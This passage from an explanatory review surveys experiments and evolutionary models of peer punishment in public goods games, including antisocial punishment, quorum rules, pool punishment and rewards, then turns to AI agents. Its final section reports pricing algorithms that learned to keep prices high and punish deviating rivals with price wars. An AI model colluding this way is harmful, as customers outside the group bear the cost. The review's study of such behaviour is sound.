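| Chance that a contributor looks like a free rider | Points needed to deter | Group's expected loss per round from mistaken fines | Net earnings when everyone contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 128 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 120 |
| 30% | 6 | 28.8 | 99.2 |
| 50% | 9 | 72 | 56 |

When punishers make mistakes, the group keeps paying for punishment even if everyone believes the threat and nobody free rides. A longer game does not reduce this cost per round. At an error rate of 50 per cent, a group that enforces full contribution earns less than the 80 tokens it would have if nobody contributed.

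The same arithmetic explains how severe penalties can do worse than mild ones. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a five-point penalty is enough to deter free riding. Doubling it to ten points deters nobody else, but doubles the group's loss from mistaken fines from 8 tokens a round to 16. A harsher penalty helps the group only if it persuades more people to contribute. It evidently did so in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, where severe punishment did better than standard punishment, though no better than no punishment at all. Their result is evidence against moderate fines when information is poor, but it does not show that mild fines beat severe ones.

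The calculation leaves out how contributors respond to undeserved fines. The students in Fehl and colleagues' study knew what everyone had contributed, but their reactions suggest that a wrongly fined contributor will often fight back, and more heavily after a large fine. She may also stop contributing, since contributing did not protect her. Either response makes severe penalties more harmful than the table implies.

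Mistaken fines also become a larger share of all fines as cooperation improves. Suppose that 90 of 100 players contribute and that each contributor has a 10 per cent chance of looking like a free rider. On average, 19 players will look like free riders, nine of them innocent. If all 100 contribute, about ten will look like free riders, all of them innocent. A fair-minded punisher in such a group therefore has good reason not to fine anyone, but if nobody punishes, free riding becomes profitable again.

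## Does the power to punish favour cooperators over exploiters in the long run?

An experiment can follow a group for only an hour or two, so researchers use mathematical models to study whether people who fine free riders would prosper over years or generations. In the early models, players could punish only free riders, and cooperators benefited greatly. When later modellers let everyone punish anyone, the benefit mostly disappeared. It returns under certain assumptions about who may punish whom, what others know about a punisher, and how much a punisher must give up.

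### How an evolutionary model compares strategies

A strategy in these models is a fixed rule, such as "contribute, and fine anyone who does not". Players follow their rules, collect their payoffs, and occasionally copy the rule of someone who is doing well. They don't think ahead or fear fines, so a fine works by making free riding less profitable, which leads fewer players to copy it. The same mathematics can describe genetic evolution, where strategies spread through offspring instead of imitation.

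*The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) uses a typical simulation with 100 players. Groups of five are repeatedly drawn at random to play one public goods game, after which they can punish one another. One player at a time copies another's rule, and each extra unit of payoff makes a player about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. Occasionally a player picks a rule at random instead. Biologists call this mutation, but it can also represent experimentation or copying errors.

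When mutation is very rare, a new rule either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. All 100 players therefore follow the same rule nearly all the time, and the modellers report the share of time the population spends on each rule. A cooperation rate of 34 per cent means that the whole population cooperates about a third of the time, not that a third of the players cooperate at any moment.

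### How punishment can stabilise cooperation, or anything else

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson made an influential case for punishment in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), based on a difference between the cost of contributing and the cost of punishing. In the running example, a contributor earns 12 tokens less than she would by free riding, however many others contribute. A punisher earns less than other contributors only when there is someone to punish. If she spends 5 tokens fining a free rider in one round out of fifty, punishing costs her an average of 0.1 tokens per round. Even a weak force in favour of punishers can offset such a small disadvantage. In the model, that force was competition between groups, in which the more cooperative groups tended to win conflicts and replace the losers.

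In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) studied "moralistic" strategies, in which players cooperate, punish those who don't, and also punish those who fail to punish. Once nearly everyone follows this rule and the punishments are large enough, a player who stops contributing or stops punishing ends up worse off.

The words in brackets in the title refer to the troubling part of the result, which is that punishment can keep a harmful custom in place just as firmly as a useful one. Suppose a custom requires each of the four players in the running example to destroy 12 of their 20 tokens every round. Refusing saves a player 12 tokens, but if the others respond with five punishment points, he loses 15. Everyone therefore complies, and the group ends each round with 32 tokens instead of 80. The calculation is the same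 as for contributing, because whether a fine deters a player depends on what compliance costs him, not on whether it benefits anyone else.

This result explains why a norm lasts once it is common, but not how it becomes common. It also depends on people punishing non-punishers, and the experimental evidence that they do so is mixed. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that if punishing benefits the punisher, it may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. Second-order free riding probably explains this limit.

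Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, proposed a way for punishment to get started. Players in their model could become "loners", who stay out of the game and take a modest fixed income instead. Loners do better than free riders who have nobody left to exploit, and a few cooperators playing together do better than loners. Each time cooperators return, some of them may be punishers, who can then keep free riders out. Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment* quotes Karl Sigmund, a member of the team, who compared the model to a game between cops and robbers that the cops win only if playing is optional.

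A recent experiment provides some evidence that groups can learn, over several "generations", to punish free riders. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had groups of ten undergraduates play one after another. Each group either left written advice for the next or had some members stay on. Fines did more damage when more people joined in, and successive groups became better at coordinating their fines. The players used punishment against defection, as in the early models, so we can infer little from the result about what happens when people also fine cooperators.

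### When anyone can punish anyone

Rand and Nowak took the model by Hauert and colleagues and removed the restriction on who could punish whom. Each player either contributes, free rides or stays out, and has a separate rule on whether to fine contributors, free riders and loners. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. They averaged the results over 100,000 random combinations of payoffs:

| | No punishment | Only cooperators punish, and only free riders | Anyone can punish anyone |
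|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Time spent cooperating | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Time spent free riding | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Time spent staying out | 48% | 8% | 37% |

With unrestricted punishment, cooperators did no better than with no punishment. Free riders did considerably better, and loners did worse as a result. In more than 98 per cent of the payoff combinations, the population cooperated less than half the time.

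The payoffs in Rand and Nowak's main example show why. Contributing costs 1 unit, and the group's contributions are worth three times as much when the participants share them out. A loner receives 1 unit, or everyone does if fewer than two people want to play. Each fine takes 1 unit from the target and costs the punisher 0.3. The table shows what happens when a newcomer with a different strategy joins a group of five:

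| What the population does | What each member earns | Newcomer | Newcomer's earnings without fines | Newcomer's earnings if all the others fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 2 | One free rider | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Everyone free rides | 0 | One loner | 1 | −3 |
| Everyone stays out | 1 | Two cooperators together | 2 each | −1 each |

Without fines, free riders replace cooperators, loners replace free riders, and cooperators replace loners in a repeating cycle. If only cooperators can punish, the cycle tends to stop with them. If everyone can punish, free riders can protect themselves just as well by fining loners, and loners can do the same by fining cooperators, so punishment in this model protects whichever strategy is already established.

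Rand and Nowak also found that the population spent 40 per cent of the time with a rule that punishes cooperators, almost as much as with one that punishes free riders (41 per cent). These figures include time when a rule was held but rarely used. For example, a population of loners who would fine any cooperator hardly ever has a cooperator to fine. In a version without loners, where everyone must play, free riding took over almost completely, and half the time the free riders had a rule to fine cooperators. Rand and Nowak conclude that evolution favours antisocial punishment there too, but chance alone would produce an even split, because a rule that nobody has occasion to use does not affect anyone's payoff.

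The problem persists in other population structures. Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki (2010) studied players who interacted only with their neighbours on a grid. Once free riders could punish too, a few cooperators could no longer invade a population of free riders, according to a summary of the work by Hauser, Nowak and Rand in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (2014). In *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012), Powers, Taylor and Bryson studied populations divided into groups, the kind of setting Boyd and colleagues had relied on. They found that antisocial punishment substantially reduced how much punishment benefited cooperation.

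### Do people who would rather stay out punish cooperators?

In Rand and Nowak's model, most of the rules for punishing cooperators belonged to loners, who stay out of the game, and free riders had such a rule only 8 per cent of the time. In laboratory games everybody has to play, and low contributors punish high contributors. Rand and Nowak suggested that many of these low contributors would have stayed out if they could, and tested this in two online experiments.

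In the first experiment, 73 people could either take a sure 50 cents or join a group of four in which each member had 40 cents and contributions were doubled. About a third took the 50 cents. All 73 then had to play a second game with new partners. Those who had taken the 50 cents gave about 20 of their 40 cents in the second game, and the others gave about 31.

The second experiment, with 196 people, added punishment to the compulsory game. Participants stated in advance how they would treat someone who gave 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cents. Compared with other participants, those who had opted out earlier chose roughly twice as much punishment for people who gave as much as they did or more, but not significantly more for low contributors.

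No one had been fined before making these choices, so revenge cannot explain them. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that the evolutionary explanation is still only one possibility. Someone who distrusts strangers might take the sure 50 cents and be more willing to fine them. The experiments also don't show that people would pay to punish a group they had chosen not to join, as loners do in the model.

### Who may punish whom

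In *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), García and Traulsen took up that last point and argued that a project's members and the people who stay out of it should be unable to punish each other. With this restriction, cooperation prevails again when mutation is rare, even though free riders can still fine cooperators. The cycle in the table shows why: free riders can no longer keep loners out, and loners can no longer keep cooperators out, but cooperators can still fine free riders.

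Hauser and colleagues found that punishment reduces cooperation when players often try strategies at random, because loners avoid all the fines that cooperators and free riders impose on each other.

They also found that frequent experimentation cancels the benefit of punishment when everyone has to play. If players in groups of five choose their rules at random, with the same payoffs as before, contributing costs a player about 0.4 units after subtracting what she gets back. When the only rules are to contribute, to contribute and fine free riders, and to free ride, a third of a free rider's companions will fine him. He can expect to lose 1.33 units, while the average cooperator pays only 0.2 in fees on top of the 0.4, so cooperators come out ahead. When all the rules are available, half of a player's companions fine free riders and half fine cooperators. Free riders and cooperators can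 then each expect to lose 2 units in fines, so free riders keep their advantage of 0.4.

This calculation assumes that players are equally likely to try either kind of punishment. In the same example, cooperators would come out ahead if about 56 per cent of companions fined free riders and 44 per cent fined cooperators, provided that both groups spent the same on fees. Rand and Nowak's own reanalysis of the 16-city experiment suggests that most people are not so even-handed. In the first round, before anyone could take revenge, students in 11 cities were significantly more likely to fine someone who had given less than they had. In the other five, which included Riyadh and Muscat, there was no significant difference. Equal chances are therefore a poor assumption for Boston, but a reasonable one for some other places.

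A rule that protected every cooperator from punishment could be too broad. *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* finds that cooperation can benefit when conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if others do, punish people who cooperate unconditionally. Unconditional cooperators help free riders persist by continuing to give regardless of what others do.

### What others know about a punisher

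In most of these models, players don't know in advance how a partner will punish, but in a model Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen published in 2012, they can. According to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation is at stake, punishment becomes more responsible*, players first decide whether to cooperate and then whether to punish others. If people can learn about a player's past punishments, fining free riders warns future partners that they will be fined for free riding. Fining cooperators gives no such warning, because a partner who expects a fine either way has no reason to cooperate.

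The running example shows roughly how much information this takes. Suppose a contributor spends 5 tokens on fining a free rider she will never meet again. If one later partner gives 20 tokens instead of nothing because of her reputation, she gets back 8. Punishing then pays if the chance of persuading him is more than five in eight, though a much smaller chance is enough if she will have several such partners.

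Reputation favours cooperators in this model because players use it to decide whether to cooperate. Outside the model, a free rider could also become known for retaliating against anyone who fines him. Hauser and colleagues cite a model by Janssen and Bushman (2008) in which punishment promotes cooperation much less when free riders can retaliate. The experiments on counter-punishment are consistent with this, since people punished less when their targets could identify them. Information about whom a player punished, and for what, is therefore more useful to cooperators than the punisher's name alone.

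Knowing that punishers exist can also help cooperation when the punishers act together. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, again allowed every possible strategy. Coordinated punishment emerged without anyone imposing it, but antisocial punishers could coordinate too, and they undermined cooperation when players could not see which kind of punishment was in force. When players could see which kind it was and adjust, a minority who supported punishing free riders was enough to sustain substantial cooperation.

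### How much punishing costs

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found that a higher fee for punishing can help cooperators, even though they need punishment to defend themselves. In their model, players on a large square grid play in overlapping groups of five with their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Each player follows one of four strategies: cooperating without punishing, free riding without punishing, cooperating and fining free riders, or free riding and fining cooperators. The fee and the fine are the same for both kinds of punisher.

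When contributions produce a high enough return, cooperators survive by clustering together, and antisocial punishers almost always die out. With a lower return, cooperators cannot survive without punishment. If the population then contains only the two kinds of punisher, the cooperators lose at every combination of the fee punishers pay and the fine they impose.

Adding free riders who don't punish can reverse this result. Where the strategies meet, these free riders earn more than the antisocial punishers because they don't pay to fine cooperators, which makes them second-order free riders on antisocial punishment. They displace the antisocial punishers and are themselves displaced by the punishing cooperators. A thin layer of these free riders forms around each cluster of punishing cooperators and shields it from the antisocial punishers. The layer moves outward until no antisocial punishers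 are left, and the cooperators then take over completely.

The shield forms only if the fee for antisocial punishment is high enough that free riders gain by not punishing. At a fee-to-fine ratio of about 1:2.2, cooperators who punish took over the whole grid. In an example with a ratio of 1:8, these cooperators, free riders who punish and free riders who don't kept displacing one another indefinitely. When the fee was even lower relative to the fine, antisocial punishers could win, and when it was too high relative to the fine, free riders won.

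This escape route may not apply well to people. It works only if players stay near the same neighbours instead of meeting at random, and only in a very large population. In one example with 640,000 players, nearly all the cooperators died out before a single small cluster began to grow. Szolnoki and Perc treat failures on smaller grids as misleading, because a successful cluster would eventually appear on a large enough one. But in a real community of a few hundred people, the cooperators would die out early.

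Cooperation also did best when punishment was weak in Rand and Nowak's model, which has no neighbourhoods. Among the payoff combinations that produced cooperation more than 65 per cent of the time, the average fine was 0.11 units, compared with 7.45 across all combinations. Fines that weak don't let free riders or loners keep cooperators out, so a high return on contributions can make cooperation succeed. In Nikiforakis and Normann's laboratory experiment, by contrast, stronger fines raised contributions. The difference makes sense if their participants punished mainly free riders, whereas players in the model can use fines to defend any strategy. Making punishment cheaper or stronger is therefore a risky way to help cooperators unless something already keeps it aimed at free riders.

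## Which rules keep punishment aimed at free riders?

A good rule blocks fines on contributors without blocking too many fines on free riders. Experimenters have tried several rules, and each has its own drawback.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In most experiments, players must accept the rules they are given. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between two communities. Members of both saw everyone's contributions and split the proceeds equally, but only members of one could pay to fine each other. People were reluctant to join that community at first, but over time they all moved there and contributed heavily.

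When people can move between communities, cooperators can leave free riders behind and gather where fines will support cooperation. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, the more cooperative participants were the first to join the communities that worked well, and they set a norm of high contributions before others arrived. Part of such a community's success may therefore come from its first members rather than its rules.

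People don't always choose sanctions. In another experiment, players voted on a single rule for their whole laboratory society, and a majority chose sanctions in only one of nine societies. The more money sanctions had cost players, the fewer voted for sanctions. The participants in *Social Norms* could choose between several kinds of sanction, and all rejected the standard version, in which individuals fine each other without first agreeing on what members owe. They preferred either peer punishment with a chance to agree on a norm or punishment by an elected judge.

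Free choice also does little to protect people who can't leave. Once everyone has moved to the community with sanctions, the free riders are there too, and the rules allow them to fine contributors.

### Voting on who may be punished

A group can deal with that problem by banning fines on contributors. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, put 160 Brown University students in fixed groups of four. Each group voted several times on whether members could fine people who gave less than the group's average, exactly the average, or more. No group ever allowed fines on above-average contributors. Of the 160 group votes, 98 allowed fines only on below-average contributors, 56 allowed no fines, and six allowed fines on people who gave exactly the average.

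About 17 per cent of individual students' votes were in favour of allowing fines on above-average contributors, and low contributors were more likely to vote that way. If these votes had been spread among the groups at random, only a handful of groups would have had a majority for such fines. Voting worked here because only a minority wanted to fine above-average contributors, and the same procedure would authorise those fines where most people wanted them. Brown is close to Boston, which had the least antisocial punishment of the 16 cities, so the result may not carry over to Athens or Muscat.

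Half of the groups first played three rounds in which anyone could fine anyone, and 28 per cent of the fines in those rounds hit above-average contributors. When Ertan and colleagues compared every pair of group members who had given different amounts, the one who gave less still earned more in 72 per cent of pairs under unrestricted punishment. This fell to 35 per cent in the first three rounds after a group voted to allow fines only on low contributors. Groups earned most under that rule, less when nobody could punish, and least when anyone could punish anyone. *Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009), the published version, describes the resulting cooperation and earnings as among the highest in the literature.

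The comparison probably makes the restricted rule look better than it is. Unrestricted punishment lasted only three rounds and always came first, when groups typically lose most to fines, and the groups under the restricted rule had chosen that rule. The group average is also an awkward threshold for fines. If all four members give nothing, each has given the average, so nobody may fine anyone. A member who gives more than the average can also cut back to it without risking a fine, and gains 60 cents for every dollar withheld. The rule itself therefore gives members no reason to go beyond the average, although in practice contributions tended to rise until shortly before the end.

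### Requiring several people to agree

A group can also require more than one person to support a fine. Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, tested this with 240 students in Siena, in groups of five that changed every round. In one condition, a fine took effect only if at least two members requested it, and failed requests cost nothing. The rule blocked more than seven in ten attempts to fine people who had given over 15 of their 20 tokens, but fewer than one in ten attempts to fine people who had given nothing. Contributions averaged 8.5 tokens, compared with 4.5 when a single member could impose a fine. By the last round, groups under the two-person rule earned 13 per cent more than they had at the end of the rounds without punishment, while groups with individual punishment earned 20 per cent less. Most of the increase in contributions under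 the two-person rule came from two of its four sessions.

Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, found a different result in Utrecht. They put 184 students in groups of four and required one, two or all three of the other members to support a fine. The two-person rule stopped 91 per cent of proposed fines against people who had given at least as much as the others' average, and unanimity stopped 98 per cent. But both rules also protected free riders. Of all the players whom someone tried to fine, 58 per cent escaped under the two-person rule and 81 per cent under unanimity. Contributions were highest when one punisher was enough and lowest under unanimity, although by the most cautious tests the difference between the one-person and two-person rules could be due to chance.

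These results are compatible, because the effect of a quorum depends on how readily people punish. In the running example, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding, so his expected fine must exceed a contributor's by more than 12. Suppose each companion decides independently whether to support a fine, and each supporter's fine takes 9 tokens if it goes ahead. The table shows how much more a free rider can expect to lose than a contributor:

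| Share of companions who would fine a free rider / a contributor | One is enough | Two must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% | 13.5 tokens | 15.3 tokens | 9.0 tokens |
| 40% / 10% | 8.1 tokens | 6.4 tokens | 1.7 tokens |

Requiring two people to agree on a punishment strengthens deterrence when people punish readily, because it removes stray fines on contributors. But if people punish sparingly, free riders often escape as well, and deterrence weakens. The rule in Siena was also easier to satisfy, because it required two of four other group members to agree instead of two of three.

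Agreement among punishers does not guarantee the group more money. In *Coordinated and uncoordinated punishment in a team investment game* (Calabuig, Jiménez-Jiménez and Olcina, 2024), a third person decided how much to return to two investors. Coordinated punishment raised both investment and returns, but the investors also punished more often, and the extra punishment cancelled the gain.

### How joint punishment could get started

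A quorum may also help with the second-order free rider problem. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups of 18 in which people first pay to signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled too. A willing punisher in a group of free riders therefore bears the cost of the signal but avoids the high cost of punishing them repeatedly. The signal has to be costly because people would otherwise bluff.

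The model also assumes that punishing has a lower total cost when people do it together. In its main example, four punishers each bear a sixteenth of the cost one would bear alone, so their total cost is a quarter as high. If group members are slightly related, as in foraging societies, and cooperation produces four times what it costs, punishers can spread from very small numbers as long as the quorum is between two and four. When cooperation produces only twice its cost, punishers must already be fairly common to spread. The free riders in this model never punish anyone. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports the result of removing that restriction.

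Many people prefer to punish when someone else does too. In *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) asked potential punishers in groups of three what they would do if the other punisher fined the target, and if the other punisher did not. The two online studies had 4,320 participants. Of the 584 who were willing to punish in at least one of these cases, 43 per cent would punish only if the other person did, 32 per cent would punish regardless, and 25 per cent would punish only if the other person did not. This fits the model, but it also points to a weakness, because nobody will punish if everyone in a group waits for someone else to do it first.

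The students in Siena showed less interest in coordinating. In one condition they fined each other in turn and could see how much each target had already lost, but they did not adjust their own fines. Casari and Luini infer that people get more satisfaction from the act of punishing than from bringing the total to the right level. A quorum can block a fine that only one person wants, but it does not make punishers stop at the right amount.

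### Paying an authority

An authority avoids some of these difficulties, because members pay for punishment in advance and don't have to decide each case. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let groups of five choose between this method and punishing free riders individually. Each player could put 50 cents into a project or sit out for a sure 40 cents. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them out. Before seeing who had contributed, players could also pay a 50-cent tax to fund a "police" that took €1 per taxpayer from anyone who had given nothing. After seeing the contributions, they could fine free riders themselves at the same price.

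From the eleventh round, the penalties also applied to people who contributed to the project but did not help to punish (second-order free riders). In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid the tax 87.5 per cent of the time, and hardly anyone fined free riders directly. If four members pay the tax, the fifth saves 50 cents by refusing but loses €4 in fines. By the usual definition, some of these fines are antisocial, because their targets gave as much to the project as the taxpayers did. Without them, though, the police would be short of funds. When the police was the only way to punish, few players paid for it until refusing the tax became punishable.

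This stability was expensive. Each player would earn €1.05 a round if all contributed and nobody paid the tax, but only €0.55 if all of them also paid it. Everyone would gain if they abolished the police together, but anyone who stopped paying alone would lose. Traulsen and colleagues set these costs to match an earlier model, so that they could see whether people prefer a stable arrangement to a profitable one. The experiment shows that people will pay for an authority and can get stuck paying for it. It provides little evidence about whether authorities are generally worth the money, because a real one could cost much less per member.

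In García and Traulsen's model, a minority of supporters can sustain a visible institution that fines free riders. In its main example, full cooperation earns each of five players 2 units, and funding the institution costs 0.7. A funder's group always has the institution, so she earns 1.3. An opportunist cooperates only where he sees an institution, so he earns 2 units if at least one of his four companions funds it and nothing otherwise. Funders and opportunists earn the same on average when about 23 per cent of players are funders, and about 73 per cent of groups then have an institution.

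Some groups give one person the job of punishing. The experiment in *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* found that people with sole power to punish used it enough to sustain cooperation. A sole punisher cannot leave the work to others or duplicate their fines, but the results depend on that person's judgement. In another experiment, groups that voted after each round on whom to punish did better than both groups in which one member decided and groups in which each member punished alone.

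### When specialised enforcers do better

A community can also enforce cooperation by refusing to cooperate with offenders instead of fining them. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to compare this method with specialised enforcers, such as police and courts. In large groups where people know little about each other, the community's threat works by contagion. Someone who meets a cheat stops cooperating, her later partners stop too, and cooperation collapses. Fear of this collapse keeps people honest, but the same contagion means that a single mistake can do great damage.

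When enforcers can do enough damage to an offender, the best arrangement in the model is for them to punish him once, as harshly as possible, after which everyone resumes cooperating. Withdrawing the community's cooperation as well would add to his punishment, but it would also reduce how much enforcers are willing to spend on punishing him, because they punish only to preserve the cooperation they benefit from. If future cooperation is worth 100 tokens to an enforcer, he will spend up to 100 to protect it, but no more than 60 if the community is going to suspend cooperation anyway and that leaves him only 60 to protect.

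The community threatens to stop cooperating only if the enforcers fail to punish an offender, which would take away the enforcers' benefits. An accidental collapse therefore takes two mistakes, one by an ordinary member and one by the enforcer who should respond. If each happens independently one time in 100, a collapse starts once in 10,000 cases, compared with once in 100 if a single mistake were enough. Where enforcers are too weak to deter people on their own, the best arrangement combines their punishments with community enforcement, such as excluding offenders from the benefits of cooperation.

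The case for enforcers in this model depends on people noticing when enforcers fail. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that real enforcers may use their power to rob the people they are supposed to protect, but regard this as much the same problem as getting enforcers to choose the right punishment. It may be harder in practice, because people restrain an enforcer by threatening to stop cooperating, and that threat fails if he can punish them for stopping. Free riders also have more reason to capture an authority than to influence one punisher among many, since whoever controls the authority can use a system of fines that everyone else has paid for.

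Central enforcement reduces feuds and stray revenge, but its failures are rarer and larger because one authority can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose 100 groups each have their own punisher, who has a 1 per cent chance of fining the contributors by mistake. On average one group suffers, and the other 99 can see that something is wrong. If one authority serves all 100 groups and has the same 1 per cent chance of applying a faulty rule, the expected number of affected groups is still one. But there is a 99 per cent chance that no group is affected and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are, in which case there is no other punisher whose decisions could reveal the error.

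### Rewards in place of fines

The simplest way to keep contributors from being fined is to remove fines altogether. In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) let some groups pay to reward each other instead. According to *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, 192 students in the Boston area played in fixed groups of four for up to 50 rounds. Depending on the condition, they could punish, reward, do both or do neither after each round. Rewards sustained contributions just as well as punishment did and left the groups with more money. When both were available, rewarding raised contributions and earnings, while punishing lowered earnings and had no effect on contributions.

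The higher earnings come partly from the design. At a ratio of 1:3, two players who each spend 2 tokens on rewarding the other both gain 4, whether or not they contribute to the project. In the Utrecht experiment, players earned more in rounds with rewards than in rounds with punishment, but a smaller share of what they could have earned, perhaps because they left many profitable rewards unused.

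Rewards also seem to need such a ratio. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* cites an experiment in which rewards worked only when the recipient gained more than the giver paid. Moving money from one player to another had no effect. Few everyday rewards are worth three times what the giver gives up, although praise, a recommendation or help from someone with time to spare may come close.

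Rewards also work better when the same players meet repeatedly and can identify who rewarded them, because they can return the favour and generous rewarders gain a useful reputation. In Utrecht, where groups changed every round and nobody knew who had rewarded whom, contributions were lower with rewards than with punishment, whether one, two or three people had to agree. The option to leave may also matter. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) found that punishment had a stronger effect than rewards when everyone had to take part, but a weaker one when people could opt out.

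People seem to prefer rewards to punishment, at least at first. In *When to Leave Carrots for Sticks* (Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch, 2020), most participants initially chose a community that could reward over one that could punish. Players can misdirect rewards as well as fines, and a third of the rewards proposed in Utrecht were for people who had given less than the others' average. Such a reward encourages free riding, but it doesn't take anything from contributors or give anyone a reason to retaliate. Rewards are therefore a safer first choice in small, lasting groups, but weaker where strangers deal with each other only once.

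### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that researchers had drawn the wrong conclusions about everyday life from the experiments. He accepted that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but he found little anthropological evidence that small societies rely on individuals who sacrifice a lot to punish free riders. People in such societies gossip about offenders, ridicule them or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice. They leave serious punishment to collective arrangements that spread the burden and limit revenge.

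Bowles, Boyd and colleagues dispute part of this in their reply, *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*. They cite ethnographic studies of societies without formal coercion, where disciplining offenders was essential to cooperation and often costly to those who did it. They also argue that people's behaviour in experiments predicts how much they cooperate in the field.

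The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles had themselves called the usual experimental punishment unrealistic. They described real punishment as something people arrange through gossip, and carry out only when they expect it to work and most of the group considers it legitimate. The two sides still disagree about how much individual punishers give up. Guala's objection is a good reason to doubt that the lone punisher of the standard game is typical, but it doesn't show that communities can manage without punishment.

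Strangers in public places occasionally punish each other. In the Athens subway experiment by Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, members of the research team either dropped litter or stood on the side of an escalator that people use for walking. More passengers knew the norm against littering than the escalator norm, but passengers enforced it less often. This may be because someone blocked on an escalator has an immediate reason to speak up.

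Gossip and avoidance are important alternatives to confrontation in daily life. For a 2020 study, Catherine Molho and colleagues collected 1,507 reports of norm violations from 257 people as they went about their lives. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power or valued the relationship. They were more likely to gossip when the offence was serious, when they had less power and when they felt disgust. One would expect this if people fear retaliation, since gossip lets a weaker person respond to an offender without facing him. But the accused may never hear the charge, which makes it harder for him to correct an error.

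People in different countries disagree about the proper response to an offence. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues reported in 2021 on a survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries. In every country, the worse people considered an offence, the more appropriate they thought confrontation, exclusion and gossip were. In countries where people rated physical confrontation and exclusion as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate. The survey recorded opinions from convenience samples, so it is better evidence of which sanctions people would accept than of which they use.

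### Small penalties first

The field evidence closest to the public goods game comes from communities that share water, fish or forests. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, users watched each other or hired monitors who answered to them. Sanctions were usually graduated, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for serious or repeated offences. Van Miltenburg and colleagues add that members of such communities typically meet regularly to identify free riders and decide on their punishment, sometimes by a vote. Because these are case studies, nobody can tell how much of the success came from graduated sanctions rather than from the monitoring, the meetings or the users' long acquaintance.

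The running example shows why small first penalties make sense when punishers can be wrong. Suppose each contributor has a 10 per cent chance of looking like a free rider in any round. If every suspicion brings a five-point fine, mistakes cost the four-person group 8 tokens a round. If a first suspicion brings only a warning, and a fine follows only when the same person is suspected again in the next round, the chance of a mistaken fine falls to 1 per cent and the cost to 0.8 tokens.

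Leniency also benefits real free riders. A free rider keeps the 12 tokens from his first offence, and if one clean round clears his record, he can free ride every other round without paying a fine. Keeping each suspicion on record for five rounds limits him to one unpunished offence every six rounds, but it also raises the cost of mistaken fines to about 3.3 tokens a round, because a contributor is then more likely to have an earlier false suspicion on her record.

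## What do AI agents do when they can punish?

AI agents punish when they can, but seldom as effectively as the students in Boston or Zurich did. Small language models have often fined one another without raising contributions. The more cooperative models have mostly preferred rewards, and some contributed generously even when nobody could sanction them.

### Punishment learned by trial and error

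Some programs have learned to punish without being instructed to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them and gradually favors the actions that earned the most reward. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which such programs set the prices of rival sellers in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and when one deviated, a temporary price war followed.

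A price war works much like a fine on a free rider. The high price is the sellers' public good, and a seller who cuts prices to punish a rival also gives up some of its own profit. This doesn't require anger, so at least some punishment can come from learning what is profitable. But customers bear the cost of the sellers' cooperation, so punishment can work within a group without benefiting anyone outside it. The price level also varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings, which fits Boyd and Richerson's conclusion that punishment can stabilise almost any custom.

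Language-model agents usually don't learn in this way during a game. They base their choices on the instructions, the record of earlier rounds and tendencies from their training. Their punishments may therefore reflect what people have written about such situations more than what has raised their payoffs in the game.

### A choice between two communities

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose a community and contributed up to 20 tokens to it. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members.

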